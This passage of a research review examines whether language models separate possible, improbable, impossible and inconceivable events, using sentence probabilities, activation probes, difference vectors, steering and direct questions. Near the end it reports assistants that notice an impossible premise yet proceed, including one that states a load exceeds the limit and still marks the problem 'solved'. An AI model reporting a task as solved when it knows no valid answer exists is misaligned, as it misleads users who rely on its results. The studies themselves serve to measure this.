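| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | Likely to less likely | 86–93% | 99% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | Likely to unlikely | 79–89% | 100% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | Likely to unlikely | 74–84% | 95% |

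Accuracy was similar on the passive versions of the laptop and nanny sentences, so the results don't depend on which sentence begins with a person.

The figures for people somewhat overstate how accurate individuals are. In the laptop and nanny sets, each sentence's score is an average of about 23 ratings, which hides individual mistakes. The researchers also excluded participants whose ratings of possible and impossible laptop sentences differed by less than one point, which almost guaranteed a perfect result on those pairs.

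Some of the models' errors are also debatable. Most of the models got 19 pairs wrong, and in four of these the human ratings also went against the official answer. For example, people found it slightly more plausible that a dentist assisted an orderly than the reverse. Other errors were clear. Only one of the five models gave "The craftsman taught the trainee" a higher score than "The trainee taught the craftsman". Ambiguity can't explain all the errors, because people's ratings of the police sentences were almost as clear-cut as for the laptop sentences, and the models still missed between 11 and 21 percent of the police pairs, though there are only 38 of them.

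Kauf and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between impossible and unlikely events. The first is that verbs restrict what can go with them. The buyer in a sentence with "buy" must be alive, and almost every use of the verb in the training text follows this rule, so a network can learn it without learning anything specific about laptops. Much simpler programs also pick it up. One that only looked up which words typically accompany a given verb and its subject got 90 percent of the laptop pairs right but did no better than chance on the nanny pairs.

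The second explanation is reporting bias. Writers may be far more likely to mention it when a boy tutors his nanny, which is rare, than when a nanny tutors a boy, which is common. This would bring the frequencies of the two events in text closer together. Reporting bias can't do the same for an event that never happens, because there are no occurrences to report, though fiction writers can describe such events as often as they like. Kauf and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. In a series of seven models, accuracy on the nanny pairs, which test unlikely events, rose steadily with model size, while even the smallest model did well on the laptop pairs.

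### Scores outside their pairs

A model can score well on pairs even if plausibility is not the main influence on its scores. When Kauf and colleagues rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1, the possible and impossible laptop sentences differed on average by 0.19 in the models and 0.78 in the human ratings. For the nanny sentences, the differences were 0.06 and 0.38. Many sentences about implausible events therefore scored higher than sentences about plausible events from other pairs.

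The models' scores for the two sentences in a pair had correlations of 0.57 to 0.95, because the sentences contain the same words. In people's ratings of the laptop sentences, the correlation was negative (−0.29). Synonyms also had a large effect on the models' scores. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" describe nearly the same event, and people's ratings of such sentences had a correlation of 0.90, but the models' scores had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. Switching between active and passive affected the models' scores less, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.93.

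### Asking the model instead

All five models in that study were base models. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested whether instruction tuning, the first step of post-training, changes the result by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the share of pairs that the log probabilities put in the right order.

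| | Mistral base | Mistral tuned | Falcon base | Falcon tuned | MPT base | MPT tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop pairs | 95% | 93% | 97% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Actor pairs | 91% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| Nanny pairs | 82% | 73% | 79% | 74% | 71% | 71% |

Tuning made little difference except on the nanny pairs, where Mistral lost nine percentage points. An improvement seemed plausible because the people who write and select the training responses have no reason to over-report unusual events. Most of the loss was in active sentences, which suggests that tuning changed how the models respond to a sentence's form as well as its content.

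The researchers also asked the models directly, using four prompts. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four, even though their log probabilities favored the right sentence in most pairs. Results for the tuned Mistral depended on the prompt. When the prompt showed both nanny sentences and asked which was more plausible, Mistral was right 84 percent of the time, more often than its log probabilities were. When the prompt defined plausibility and asked for a yes or no about one sentence, Mistral was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance.

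So a wrong answer from these models was poor evidence that their probabilities lacked the information. All three models date from 2023, and today's assistants follow instructions far more reliably, so the comparison might well give a different result now. Repeating the comparison with the strongest commercial models is difficult because companies increasingly restrict access to log probabilities.

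### Cakes in freezers

None of these pairs includes an event like baking a cake inside a freezer, where every word suits the verb and only a law of nature makes the event impossible. Hu, Sosa and Ullman included such events in their seventy items. Each item has one opening, such as "chilling a drink using", and an ending for each of the four modal categories. For the models, they added a fifth, ungrammatical ending ("onto"). They measured each ending's average surprisal per token, given its opening, in five base models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

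In every model, average surprisal rose in the expected order: probable, improbable, impossible, inconceivable and ungrammatical. Each step was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how common the endings are in general. Word frequency alone would have lowered surprisal at the last two steps, because endings like "yesterday" are more common in text than endings like "a freezer".

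The scores also predicted people's likelihood ratings, which averaged 92.2 out of 100 for probable events and 45.6 for improbable ones. Most of the agreement came from the large drop between possible and impossible events. In the two lowest categories, people rated nearly every event close to zero, while the models' scores varied widely.

In this region, text probability differs between events that people rate as equally likely. This could be because people have more reason to write about baking a cake in a freezer than in a sigh, though both are impossible. They might describe the mistake, joke about it or explain why it wouldn't work. Hu, Sosa and Ullman think their results fit best with the view that people and models make the distinction in different ways. People may notice that a sigh is the wrong type of thing to bake in, much as a program reports an error when asked for the square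 root of a word, while the statistics of language may be enough for a model.

To find out whether simple counting would do, the researchers tested a program with no neural network, called ∞-gram, on 2.6 trillion tokens of text. It finds the longest final stretch of the prompt that occurs in this text and counts what comes next:

P(token) = (times this token followed + 0.1) / (times the stretch occurred + 0.1 × vocabulary size)

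If neither "freezer" nor "sigh" ever followed the stretch the program found, and each word is one token, both counts are zero and both words get the same probability. The program did not separate any of the four modal categories from its neighbour, though it gave the ungrammatical endings slightly lower probabilities than the inconceivable ones.

The neural models must therefore have generalised from other text, which this program could not do. They could have done so without learning any physics. A model can favour "snow" over "yesterday" after "chilling a drink using" just because "snow" occurs in similar texts to words about cold things. The items were not designed to separate this kind of association from possibility.

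Hu, Sosa and Ullman also tested one model, OLMo-7B, at ten stages of training, from 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Its probabilities first separated ungrammatical endings from the rest, then probable events from improbable ones and impossible events from inconceivable ones, and finally improbable events from impossible ones. Young children also have particular trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones, and often say that an unusual event could never happen. The researchers warn against treating training as a model of childhood, and a single training run is weak evidence that other models learn these distinctions in the same order.

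### When the topic points the wrong way

In most of the tests so far, the possible event was also the typical one, and its words suited the topic. James Michaelov and colleagues separated these properties in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, using English sentences from an earlier study of human reading, each with five endings. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" could end with "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". The first three are possible because they are people, but only "doctor" is typical. "Medication" and "stamp" are impossible because neither can discover anything, though "medication" fits the topic.

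The paper reports 35 base models in its text but lists English scores for 40, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in that list.

| Possible ending | Against "medication" | Against "stamp" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, fits the topic) | 86–98% | 95–100% |
| patient (unusual, fits the topic) | 69–79% | 87–99% |
| guest (unusual, off the topic) | 17–43% | 68–85% |

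On sentences like the one about the guest and the medication, every model scored between 17 and 43 percent, which is worse than guessing. Each model gave the impossible event the higher probability in more than half of the pairs, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters did so in 83 percent of them.

The pattern was similar in Mandarin, where the researchers tested 25 suitable models on 57 pairs. The hardest comparison was between sentences like "The student hung the math problem", which is possible if the problem is on paper, and "The student baffled the math problem". The models got 22 to 50 percent of these right. Even when the impossible word did not fit the topic, they got only 47 to 69 percent right, so Mandarin was harder for them than English.

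Michaelov and colleagues also tested whether the models' results on the English pairs depended on how common each ending was, how strongly it was associated with the rest of the sentence, and how plausible people rated it. Each factor had an effect after they controlled for the other two. Models were right more often when the possible word was common, typical and on topic, and wrong more often when the impossible word had those qualities. The main comparison does not control for word frequency, which the researchers call a possible confound and recommend studying further.

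To test the effects of size and training, they used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. These are the results for four of the ten fully trained sizes.

| Parameters | doctor / medication | guest / stamp | guest / medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 61% | 56% | 30% |
| 160 million | 82% | 72% | 33% |
| 1.4 billion | 90% | 77% | 25% |
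| 12 billion | 92% | 74% | 29% |

The last column hardly changes while the number of parameters grows by a factor of more than 800. Training made the largest Pythia worse on the hardest pairs. Its accuracy was 46 percent when its parameters were still random, 37 percent after 2,000 training steps, and 29 percent after 143,000. Over the same period, its accuracy on doctors against medications rose from 43 to 92 percent. It seems to have learned early which words belong to a topic, and nothing it learned later outweighed that on the hardest pairs.

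Even so, we can't infer from these results how the best current systems would do, because the largest model in the English list has 14 billion parameters. In the colour tests, which included models of up to 540 billion parameters, larger models did much better, although earlier work on small models had found no gain from size.

### Is the impossible sentence really less likely as text?

Language models are trained to predict text, not to judge events, so an impossible sentence might sometimes be a better prediction than a possible one. In the framework that Hu and colleagues developed for grammar, part of a sentence's probability comes from writers who word an ordinary message badly. Someone who means that doctors discovered a cure while testing a medication could carelessly write that the cure "was discovered by the medication". That mistake may be more likely to appear in text than a sentence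 about a guest discovering a cure, which is possible but which hardly anyone sets out to write.

If so, a model that gives the medication the higher probability would accurately reflect its training text. Michaelov and colleagues did not test this. This explanation is also less convincing for the parking ticket, because it's hard to think of an ordinary message that would come out as a ticket given by a brake. A simpler explanation seems better for that example, namely that the model raises the probability of any word connected with cars.

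People show a similar effect while reading. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment in which a text about visiting an art museum exhibition ended with somebody "waiting in a long …". Both "painting" and "toothbrush" are nonsense here, and people asked to complete the sentence were equally unlikely to suggest either. Yet measurements taken during reading indicated that they had expected "painting" more strongly. Its association with art museums affected what people expected as they read, but not how they chose to complete the sentence. A language model's probabilities may correspond more closely to those expectations than to the chosen completions.

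### Why the studies disagree

On the laptop pairs, models were right at least 93 percent of the time, and on the guest and medication pairs at most 43 percent. In both cases, the impossible event is a lifeless thing doing something that only a person or an animal can do, which Lepori and colleagues would call inconceivable rather than impossible. So the difference in accuracy must come from other features of the sentences.

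A teacher buying a laptop is typical as well as possible, and typicality affects how well models do. When the possible event is a doctor discovering a cure and the impossible one is a stamp discovering it, replacing "doctor" with "guest" makes the possible event less typical. Such replacements lower average accuracy from almost 100 percent to about 77 percent, although guests are as capable of discovering things as doctors are. A test whose possible events are all typical can't show whether a model separates the possible from the impossible or only the typical from everything else.

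Fit with the topic is another possible explanation, but it can't account for the success on the laptop pairs. Both sentences in a laptop pair contain the same words, so they fit the topic equally well. To get these pairs right, a model has to use information about who did what to whom. Michaelov and colleagues' results show that association can outweigh this information when the two conflict, but they don't show that the information is missing.

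An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Michaelov and colleagues also describe, fits this view. In one item, a camper without a pillow fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are unusual but would work, while water would not. The experimenters chose workable and unworkable options that were about equally related to the story. GPT-3 gave the workable option a higher probability on average, while the much smaller BERT and RoBERTa did not do so consistently. This experiment is also one of the few tests in which the answer depends on the physical properties of objects.

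Average probabilities can differ clearly between two categories even when many individual pairs are in the wrong order, so the share of correct pairs is more useful for judging whether a particular event is possible. Jones and colleagues reported averages but not the share of pairs that GPT-3 got right. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also based their main conclusions on differences between categories, though they found that comparisons within single items largely followed the same order.

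Hu, Sosa and Ullman found that their models separated probable from improbable events well, while those of Kauf and colleagues had trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies used different kinds of events. Whether a boy could tutor his nanny depends on the people involved, and an actor may well win a "battle" against rivals at an audition. Chilling a drink with snow depends less on the circumstances, so fewer contexts make it likely to be written.

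Each group tested only a few kinds of impossibility. Michaelov and colleagues tested only lifeless things in roles that require living ones, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman's inconceivable events all put an abstract noun where a physical object belongs. Kauf and colleagues propose harder cases for future work, such as "She gave birth to her mother" and "After 10 coin tosses, she got 12 heads." The words in these sentences go together naturally, and neither a rule about the verb nor an association with the topic would help to identify the event as impossible, because that requires working out its consequences.

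Lepori and colleagues later added biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings, and tested models with up to 13 billion parameters on these and on the sentences that Kauf, Michaelov and their colleagues had used. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, sentence probability never separated the categories better than a measure of the network's internal activity, and it was sometimes much worse. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested ambiguous Turkish clauses that could describe either of two nouns, as if "barking" could grammatically describe either a dog or its owner. Turkish speakers successfully used plausibility to choose between the nouns, but the models' log probabilities did not show the same success.

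### What a story changes

An event that is implausible on its own can become sensible in context. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues tested this effect in language models with a hundred short stories from a neuroscience experiment. "The girl had a little beak" is strange by itself, but not after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween." In each of the six models, a supporting sentence like this one raised the probability of the strange word (here, "beak") in at least 93 percent of the stories. The word was also more probable after the supporting sentence than after an irrelevant one, such as "Anna was definitely a very cute child," in at least 90 percent of them.

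When the researchers scored the whole sentence instead of the single word, it was more probable after the costume sentence than after the irrelevant one only 76 to 84 percent of the time. The sentence continues "and a bright yellow tail", which is less surprising once "beak" has suggested that the girl has bird parts. In some cases these later words were more probable after the irrelevant sentence. Scoring the whole sentence therefore hides part of the difference that is clear at "beak". The same could happen in other minimal pairs where the odd word comes early.

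Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, ran a similar test on nine newer models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion. They first confirmed that, without special context, the models gave higher probabilities to typical events, such as Mary digging a hole with a shovel rather than a fork. Then they introduced Mary as a surprising person. By the end of the sentence that follows, people tend to read the fork version more easily than the shovel version, because the introduction leads them to expect something worth telling.

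The introduction made the fork more probable than it was when Mary was boring, but all nine models still gave the shovel a higher probability. Liu, Oh and Demberg point out that Mary might use countless unusual tools, and a reader can expect one of them without expecting any one in particular. A model has to divide its probability among them. To illustrate with invented numbers, 40 unusual tools, including the fork, might each have a probability of 0.001 in a neutral story, and the shovel 0.6. After the introduction, each unusual tool might have 0.015 and the shovel 0.2. An unusual tool of some kind is now three times as likely as the shovel (0.6 against 0.2), but the shovel is still 13 times as likely as the fork.

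A minimal pair compares only the shovel and the fork and would miss this change, so the researchers also had the models complete the sentences. After an introduction that called for something unusual, the completions became more varied and less typical, as one would expect if the probability had spread over many odd tools.

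## Do models know more about possibility than their output probabilities show?

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* found that language models tend to give an impossible event a higher probability than a possible one when the impossible event suits the topic and the possible one is unusual. For example, they typically give "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "traveler", although only the traveler could fund anything. But before a model produces a probability, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in each layer. Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, for example, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. These numbers could contain information about whether an event is possible even when the topic has more influence on the final prediction.

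### Reading a distinction from the activations

Kauf and colleagues looked for this information in the models whose sentence probabilities they had tested. At each layer they trained a probe, a small classifier that calculates the probability that a sentence is plausible from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. The probe learned its weights from sentences that researchers had labelled, and the language model did not change. As an upper limit, they used a probe that took people's average ratings as input instead of activations.

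The probes reached this limit on the laptop sentences in the late layers and sometimes in the middle ones, but most fell short of it on the nanny sentences. A probe trained on laptop sentences was less accurate on nanny sentences, so it had probably learned the rule that buyers must be alive, not plausibility in general.

Probes had more trouble switching between active and passive sentences. In the early layers, probes trained on only one form did worse than chance on the other. A probe uses whatever feature separates its training sentences, which may not be the one the researchers intended. Here the probes probably relied on the first noun, since the plausible laptop sentence begins with a person in the active form and a thing in the passive. Probes trained on both forms did well on both.

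Lepori and colleagues used a simpler method with fewer opportunities for this kind of fitting. They took pairs of sentences from two modal categories, ran both through a model, and recorded the activations at the final full stop in one layer. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ (activations of sentence A − activations of sentence B)

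They call the result a modal difference vector. The subtraction largely cancels what the two sentences in a pair share, such as the drink and the chilling, and the averaging shrinks differences specific to one pair. To sort a new pair, they multiply each sentence's activations by the matching entries of v and add up the products to get the sentence's projection. They assign the sentence with the larger projection to category A.

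As an example with invented numbers, suppose a token had only two activations. Two probable sentences have activations (3, 1) and (4, 5), and the impossible sentences paired with them have (1, 2) and (1, 5). The differences are (2, −1) and (3, 0), which average to (2.5, −0.5). For a new pair with activations (2, 4) and (1, 3), the projections onto this average are 5 − 2 = 3 and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. The first is larger, so the method classifies the first sentence as the probable one.

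### Tests on other kinds of event

Lepori and colleagues built their vectors from the items of Hu, Sosa and Ullman, with a separate vector for each of the six pairs of categories. To choose a layer, they built a vector from four fifths of the items and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth. They kept the layer with the best results and rebuilt the vector from all the items. Hu, Sosa and Ullman estimate that sentences from the four categories are about equally frequent in text, so frequency alone should not separate them.

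The researchers then tested the vectors on three other collections. One includes events that biology rules out, whereas the original impossible events break physical laws. The other two contain the laptop sentences and sentences like the one about the microscope, where the misplaced word names a lifeless object rather than something abstract, such as "sigh".

The study covered eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. It compared the vectors with sentence probabilities, random directions, and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most in ordinary text). In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability at separating every pair of categories in the new collections. Results were mixed in the six smaller models, where sentence probability was better at separating probable events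 from inconceivable ones. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a press release about the study, puts the vectors' accuracy on improbable and impossible events at roughly 85 percent.

The vectors also did well on the pairs most likely to cause errors. Only the vectors reliably sorted both the laptop pairs and pairs like the traveler and the microscope. Sentence probability handled the first kind but systematically failed on the second, and principal components had the opposite strengths.

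The comparison slightly favours the vectors, because the researchers used their labels to help build them, while a sentence's probability uses no labels. But labels also helped to choose the best principal component, and the vectors still did better overall. More seriously, none of the three new collections contains both impossible and inconceivable events, so the evidence that a vector can separate a cake in a freezer from a cake in a sigh comes only from items of the same design as those used to build it.

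The distinctions appeared in a consistent order as models grew, as training progressed, and from early layers to late ones. Models first separated inconceivable events from all the others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. This order does not fit a single scale of likelihood. People rate impossible and inconceivable events as almost equally unlikely, so on such a scale they should have been among the last to separate. Their early separation fits Kauf and colleagues' view that the kinds of word a verb accepts are readily apparent from text.

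### Agreement with people

People often disagree about whether an event is possible, and the vectors can partly predict how their answers will split. Lepori and colleagues projected each sentence onto the three vectors for neighbouring categories. They used these projections in a regression to predict the share of people who choose each answer, leaving out the sentence being predicted. A second regression used only the sentence's log probability. These are some of the estimates for Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), next to the share of people who said the event was possible.

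| Someone is about to … | From the vectors | From sentence probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 0.99 | 0.70 | 100% |
| clean a road | 0.94 | 0.62 | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 0.09 | 0.57 | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 0.94 | 0.59 | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.67 | 0.63 | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.25 | 0.60 | 5% |

The estimates from sentence probability hardly change from row to row, probably because a regression with an uninformative predictor predicts the average answer. The estimates from the vectors are much better, though 0.25 is high for staying awake for five years, which no human could do.

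The fifth row shows a limit of the comparison. Barely half of the people thought that somebody could stay awake for five days, although people have stayed awake for more than ten. The vectors' estimate of 0.67 is higher than the survey figure, and so closer to the truth. Because the regression is trained on people's answers, accurate predictions show that the activations reflect what people consider possible. In the press release, Lepori describes the findings as evidence that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". That may be right, but a model that had learned which events people treat as possible, without learning why, could produce much the same table.

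### Possibility or something close to it?

A direction that separates possible from impossible events might track another property that differs between them. Lepori and colleagues therefore compared the projections with people's ratings of sentences on many scales. The direction separating probable from improbable events mainly tracked how likely people thought the events were. The direction separating improbable from impossible events was harder to interpret, because it correlated with how likely the event seemed, how easy the sentence was to picture, whether it made sense and how grammatical it seemed.

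The vector that separates impossible from inconceivable events tracked how easy a sentence was to picture and whether it brought physical objects or places to mind. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may use imagination to tell these categories apart. A simpler explanation is that their impossible events involve things like freezers, while their inconceivable ones involve sighs, numbers and yesterday. Subtracting one from the other would give a direction for concrete nouns even in a model with no information about possibility. This explanation doesn't work as well for the vector that separates probable from inconceivable events, because in the larger models that vector also sorted the laptop sentences, where every noun is concrete.

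Other concepts can overlap in a similar way. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) calculated one vector for whether a statement is plausible and another for whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. Each vector could control the corresponding judgments of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but the two concepts shared directions in the activations. So even if a vector sorts sentences correctly or changes a model's answers, it may represent more than the concept it is named after.

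A stricter test separately varies the other property a probe might be detecting. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) did this for grammar by training probes on plausible sentences and testing them on implausible ones. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on average, so the probes were mostly not detecting plausibility. The corresponding test for possibility, which a correlation with ratings can't replace, would need impossible events that are easy to picture, such as a pig flying over a barn, and possible events that are hard to picture, such as a committee postponing a decision.

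The four modal categories also leave out contradictions. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. One statement described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. The model chose the right label 55 percent of the time and called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes. A probe for whether a statement was coherent reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own labels scored 0.67 when reduced to coherent or not coherent.

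Classifiers given only the words performed near chance, so the probe had not simply learned a list of suspicious words. However, all the coherent statements were controls written to match an incoherent one, which could have introduced other differences between the two sets. Lee concludes that the model's activations contain structure related to coherence, but not necessarily a concept of impossibility.

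### Does the model use the information?

Even a perfect probe could detect information that has no effect on the model's output. Researchers test for an effect by steering, or adding a vector to the model's activations while it writes. Lepori and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment on two models with thirty sentence openings. After "Someone measured the furniture using a", Gemma 2 normally wrote "tape measure". Its continuations included "telescope" and "microscope" with the vector for impossible events, and "word" with the vector for inconceivable events. Other attempts failed. For example, Llama 3.2 still wrote about people hitting balls with bats and clubs when steered with the inconceivable vector.

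To measure the overall effect of steering, the researchers calculated how surprising the new words were to the unsteered model. Surprisal rose from the normal continuations to the improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones, as they expected. But this measure depends on text probability, which had already proved an unreliable sign of possibility. Almost any strong disturbance of the activations would also produce surprising words, and the researchers compared steering only with no steering, not with random vectors. The experiment therefore shows that the vectors can affect what a model writes, but it provides little evidence about whether the model normally uses them to separate possible from impossible events.

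Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, made the missing comparison for a different kind of impossibility. They gave eleven assistants, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, mathematical and programming questions that have no valid answer. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, but a model may answer 0. Using a difference of averages, they found a direction in the activations before the model had written anything that ranked a random impossible question above a random answerable one about 94 percent of the time.

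They then steered with this direction. In one model, Mistral 7B, they pushed it towards "impossible" on programming questions that it had been answering normally. At four increasing steering strengths, the share of replies that switched to treating the question as invalid was 2, 2, 13 and 35 percent. Random directions had almost no effect. The researchers labelled the replies with AI help, so the exact percentages are less certain than the trend.

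The models apparently answer anyway because training an assistant to refuse dangerous requests doesn't teach it to decline impossible ones, even when the relevant information is available. Du and Hu compared their direction with the one that earlier research had linked to refusing harmful requests. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Du and Hu say they use "the model knows" as shorthand for the presence of a readable signal, without claiming that the model will act on it. Their questions break formal rules, so the result may not carry over to physical impossibilities such as baking a cake in a freezer.

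### What a sentence's probability leaves out

A model can represent a distinction that its text probabilities don't show clearly, partly because the two measurements are taken at different points in the sentence. A sentence's probability combines the model's predictions of each word from the words before it. When the model assigned a probability to "microscope", it had read only that the research was funded by something, and a microscope suits the topic. The modal difference vectors use the activations at the full stop, after the model has processed the whole sentence.

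Training on prediction can lead a network to keep information about whether an event is possible. A sentence about an impossible event is more likely to belong to a fairy tale, a joke or a list of mistakes, and the text that follows depends on which of these it is. The information can therefore reduce the loss on later text even if it did not lower the probability of the sentence itself. On this view, a sentence's token probabilities leave out much of the information the model has about it.

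The gap may also be smaller for easier sentences and newer models. The nine models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 gave every plausible sentence a higher probability than its implausible partner when no context made the implausible one likely. Unlike the sentences about microscopes, those pairs did not make the implausible sentence fit the topic better.

### Asking the model directly

Researchers can also ask assistants directly whether something is possible. In 2023, small assistants often did no better than chance on such questions, even when their log probabilities favoured the right sentence. Current assistants do far better, but their accuracy depends heavily on whether the question is about possibility or something else.

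For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 tasks, each with an impossible premise surrounded by numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. A typical task involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. The title refers to a person who lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. Some assistants recommend walking because the distance is short, which would leave the car at home. Of the twelve assistants tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining the task 55 percent of the time. Eight did so less than 30 percent of the time. The researchers kept tasks that had already made a strong model fail, so these figures don't estimate how often assistants make such mistakes in ordinary use.

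Some replies mentioned the problem and then carried out the task anyway. For these cases, Wu and colleagues asked four of the assistants about the premise alone, and more than 90 percent of the replies rejected it. This shows that the wording of a request can override a correct judgment. The result is weaker evidence about the replies that never mentioned the problem, because the follow-up questions did not cover them.

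Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, used problems in which familiarity is almost no help. They described steel beams under a load and spinning disks, and set each load or speed a known percentage above or below the point of collapse or bursting. In one example, a beam can carry 1.701 times a reference load, and the problem gives it a load of 2.211 times the reference. Nothing about how people usually write would make 2.211 look impossible. The stated values alone distinguished possible from impossible designs barely better than chance, so a model has to calculate the limit.

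When asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 it was given. Some of these designs were only 0.03 percent beyond the limit. Neither model rejected a possible design. But when the models were asked for a full set of engineering results and told to decline if any result had no valid value, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs and Gemini accepted 6 of the 20. In ten of its replies, Opus 5 stated that the load or speed exceeded the limit and still marked the problem "solved".

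Not every model shows this split between judging and answering. In the main tests, which asked for full results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received and no possible ones. But OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna recognised only 14 of 20 impossible disks even when asked directly whether they were possible and nothing else.

### Comparing the three readings

A sentence's probability, a model's activations and its explicit answer can all carry information about possibility, but they are unreliable for different reasons. The sentence's probability also depends on its topic and wording. A direction in the activations may track a related property instead of possibility, such as how easy an event is to picture. An explicit answer depends on what the user asks and on tendencies learned in post-training, such as completing whatever task the user sets.

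A model's explicit answer to a question also comes from its token probabilities. If it answers "no" when asked whether a microscope could fund research, "no" had a high probability after that question. The output probabilities therefore do reflect possibility, but more clearly in the reply to a question than in the probability of a sentence describing the event.

The most accurate reading depends on the model and the problem. In Lee's small model, the probe was more accurate than the answers. The strongest assistants' answers about Yang and Wang's beams were all correct, so no probe would be needed. None of these studies took all three readings from one model on the same sentences, so the differences in accuracy may partly reflect the models and materials.

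An assistant that reasons before it replies can also produce information that was not available in its activations when it finished reading. For example, it may need several steps to calculate a beam's collapse load before it can determine that the stated load is too high. A correct answer then shows that the model can work out that the load is impossible, but not that its activations already encoded this before it began reasoning.

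## How do models handle situations that are rarely or never written about?

Baking a cake in a freezer is a strange idea, but cakes and freezers are common topics, so a model has plenty of text about both. It has far less text about many real situations, because people write about them rarely, in unusual words or not at all. In these cases, the model's probabilities also depend on how well it has learned the distribution of text.

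### Contexts with many continuations

Suppose a phrase occurs 1,000 times in the training text. If two words follow it equally often, the training text has about 500 examples of each, but if 500 words do, it has only about two of each. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) argues that the distribution over 500 words is harder to learn, and that small samples are only part of the reason.

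They analysed a simplified network in which k of the d words in the vocabulary are equally likely to come next. The number of such contexts that the network's last layer can store is proportional to 1/k. Late in training, the remaining error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately

k(d − k) / (t × d)

where t is the training time. When k is small compared with the vocabulary, this is close to k/t. After the same amount of training, a context with ten possible continuations therefore has about ten times the error of a context with one.

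The researchers tested this in a real network by training a small transformer on text generated from the word statistics of a collection of children's stories, so they knew the true probability of every next word. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the network's predictions were less accurate for those that had more possible next words. It consistently gave too much probability to words that never came next in the data.

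Hewitt and colleagues described a model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. The new results suggest the uniform part is larger in some contexts than in others. Many words can follow "chilling a drink using", so error may account for more of a strange ending's probability there than after a phrase with one usual continuation.

Nobody knows the true distribution of natural text, so for larger models Zucchet and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 as a stand-in. They measured how far the predictions of the 1-billion-parameter version differed from it. The pattern was similar but less clear. In some rare contexts the two models agreed closely because they could copy the next word from earlier in the passage. A model can also predict the next word well in a rare context that resembles common ones, and the problem shrinks as models get larger.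 The comparison only shows where a small model differs from a larger one, and both may differ from what people write.

### Rare words

A rare word lowers a sentence's probability, but a model can still tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. White and Arase (2026) separated these two effects in *FreqBLiMP* using grammatical minimal pairs. They generated 67,000 pairs at each of three levels of word frequency and tested seven base models with up to 72 billion parameters. One pair from the rarest level is "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced".

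The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest, which is a factor of about 13 if the logarithms are natural. But the share of pairs the models got right fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. At the rarest level, 86 percent of the word combinations the researchers checked, such as a verb with its object, never occurred in a large collection of American English. The models had probably seen few of these combinations and still applied the grammar to them.

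Accuracy fell most where the answer depends on a fact about one word. To reject "weren't flounced", for example, a model has to know that "flounce" can't take an object. In one group of passive sentences, average accuracy fell by 14 points, from 80 percent. In the groups where the models got worse, three native speakers couldn't decide on 16 percent of the common-word pairs and 33 percent of the rarest-word pairs, often because they didn't know a word.

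Similarly, a model may well be able to judge some rarely mentioned events from a general rule, but not others. If it has learned that buyers must be alive, it can apply that rule to a rarely mentioned kind of buyer, as long as it represents the buyer as a person. But it can't use a general rule to work out whether an obscure tool can cut glass, because that depends on the particular tool.

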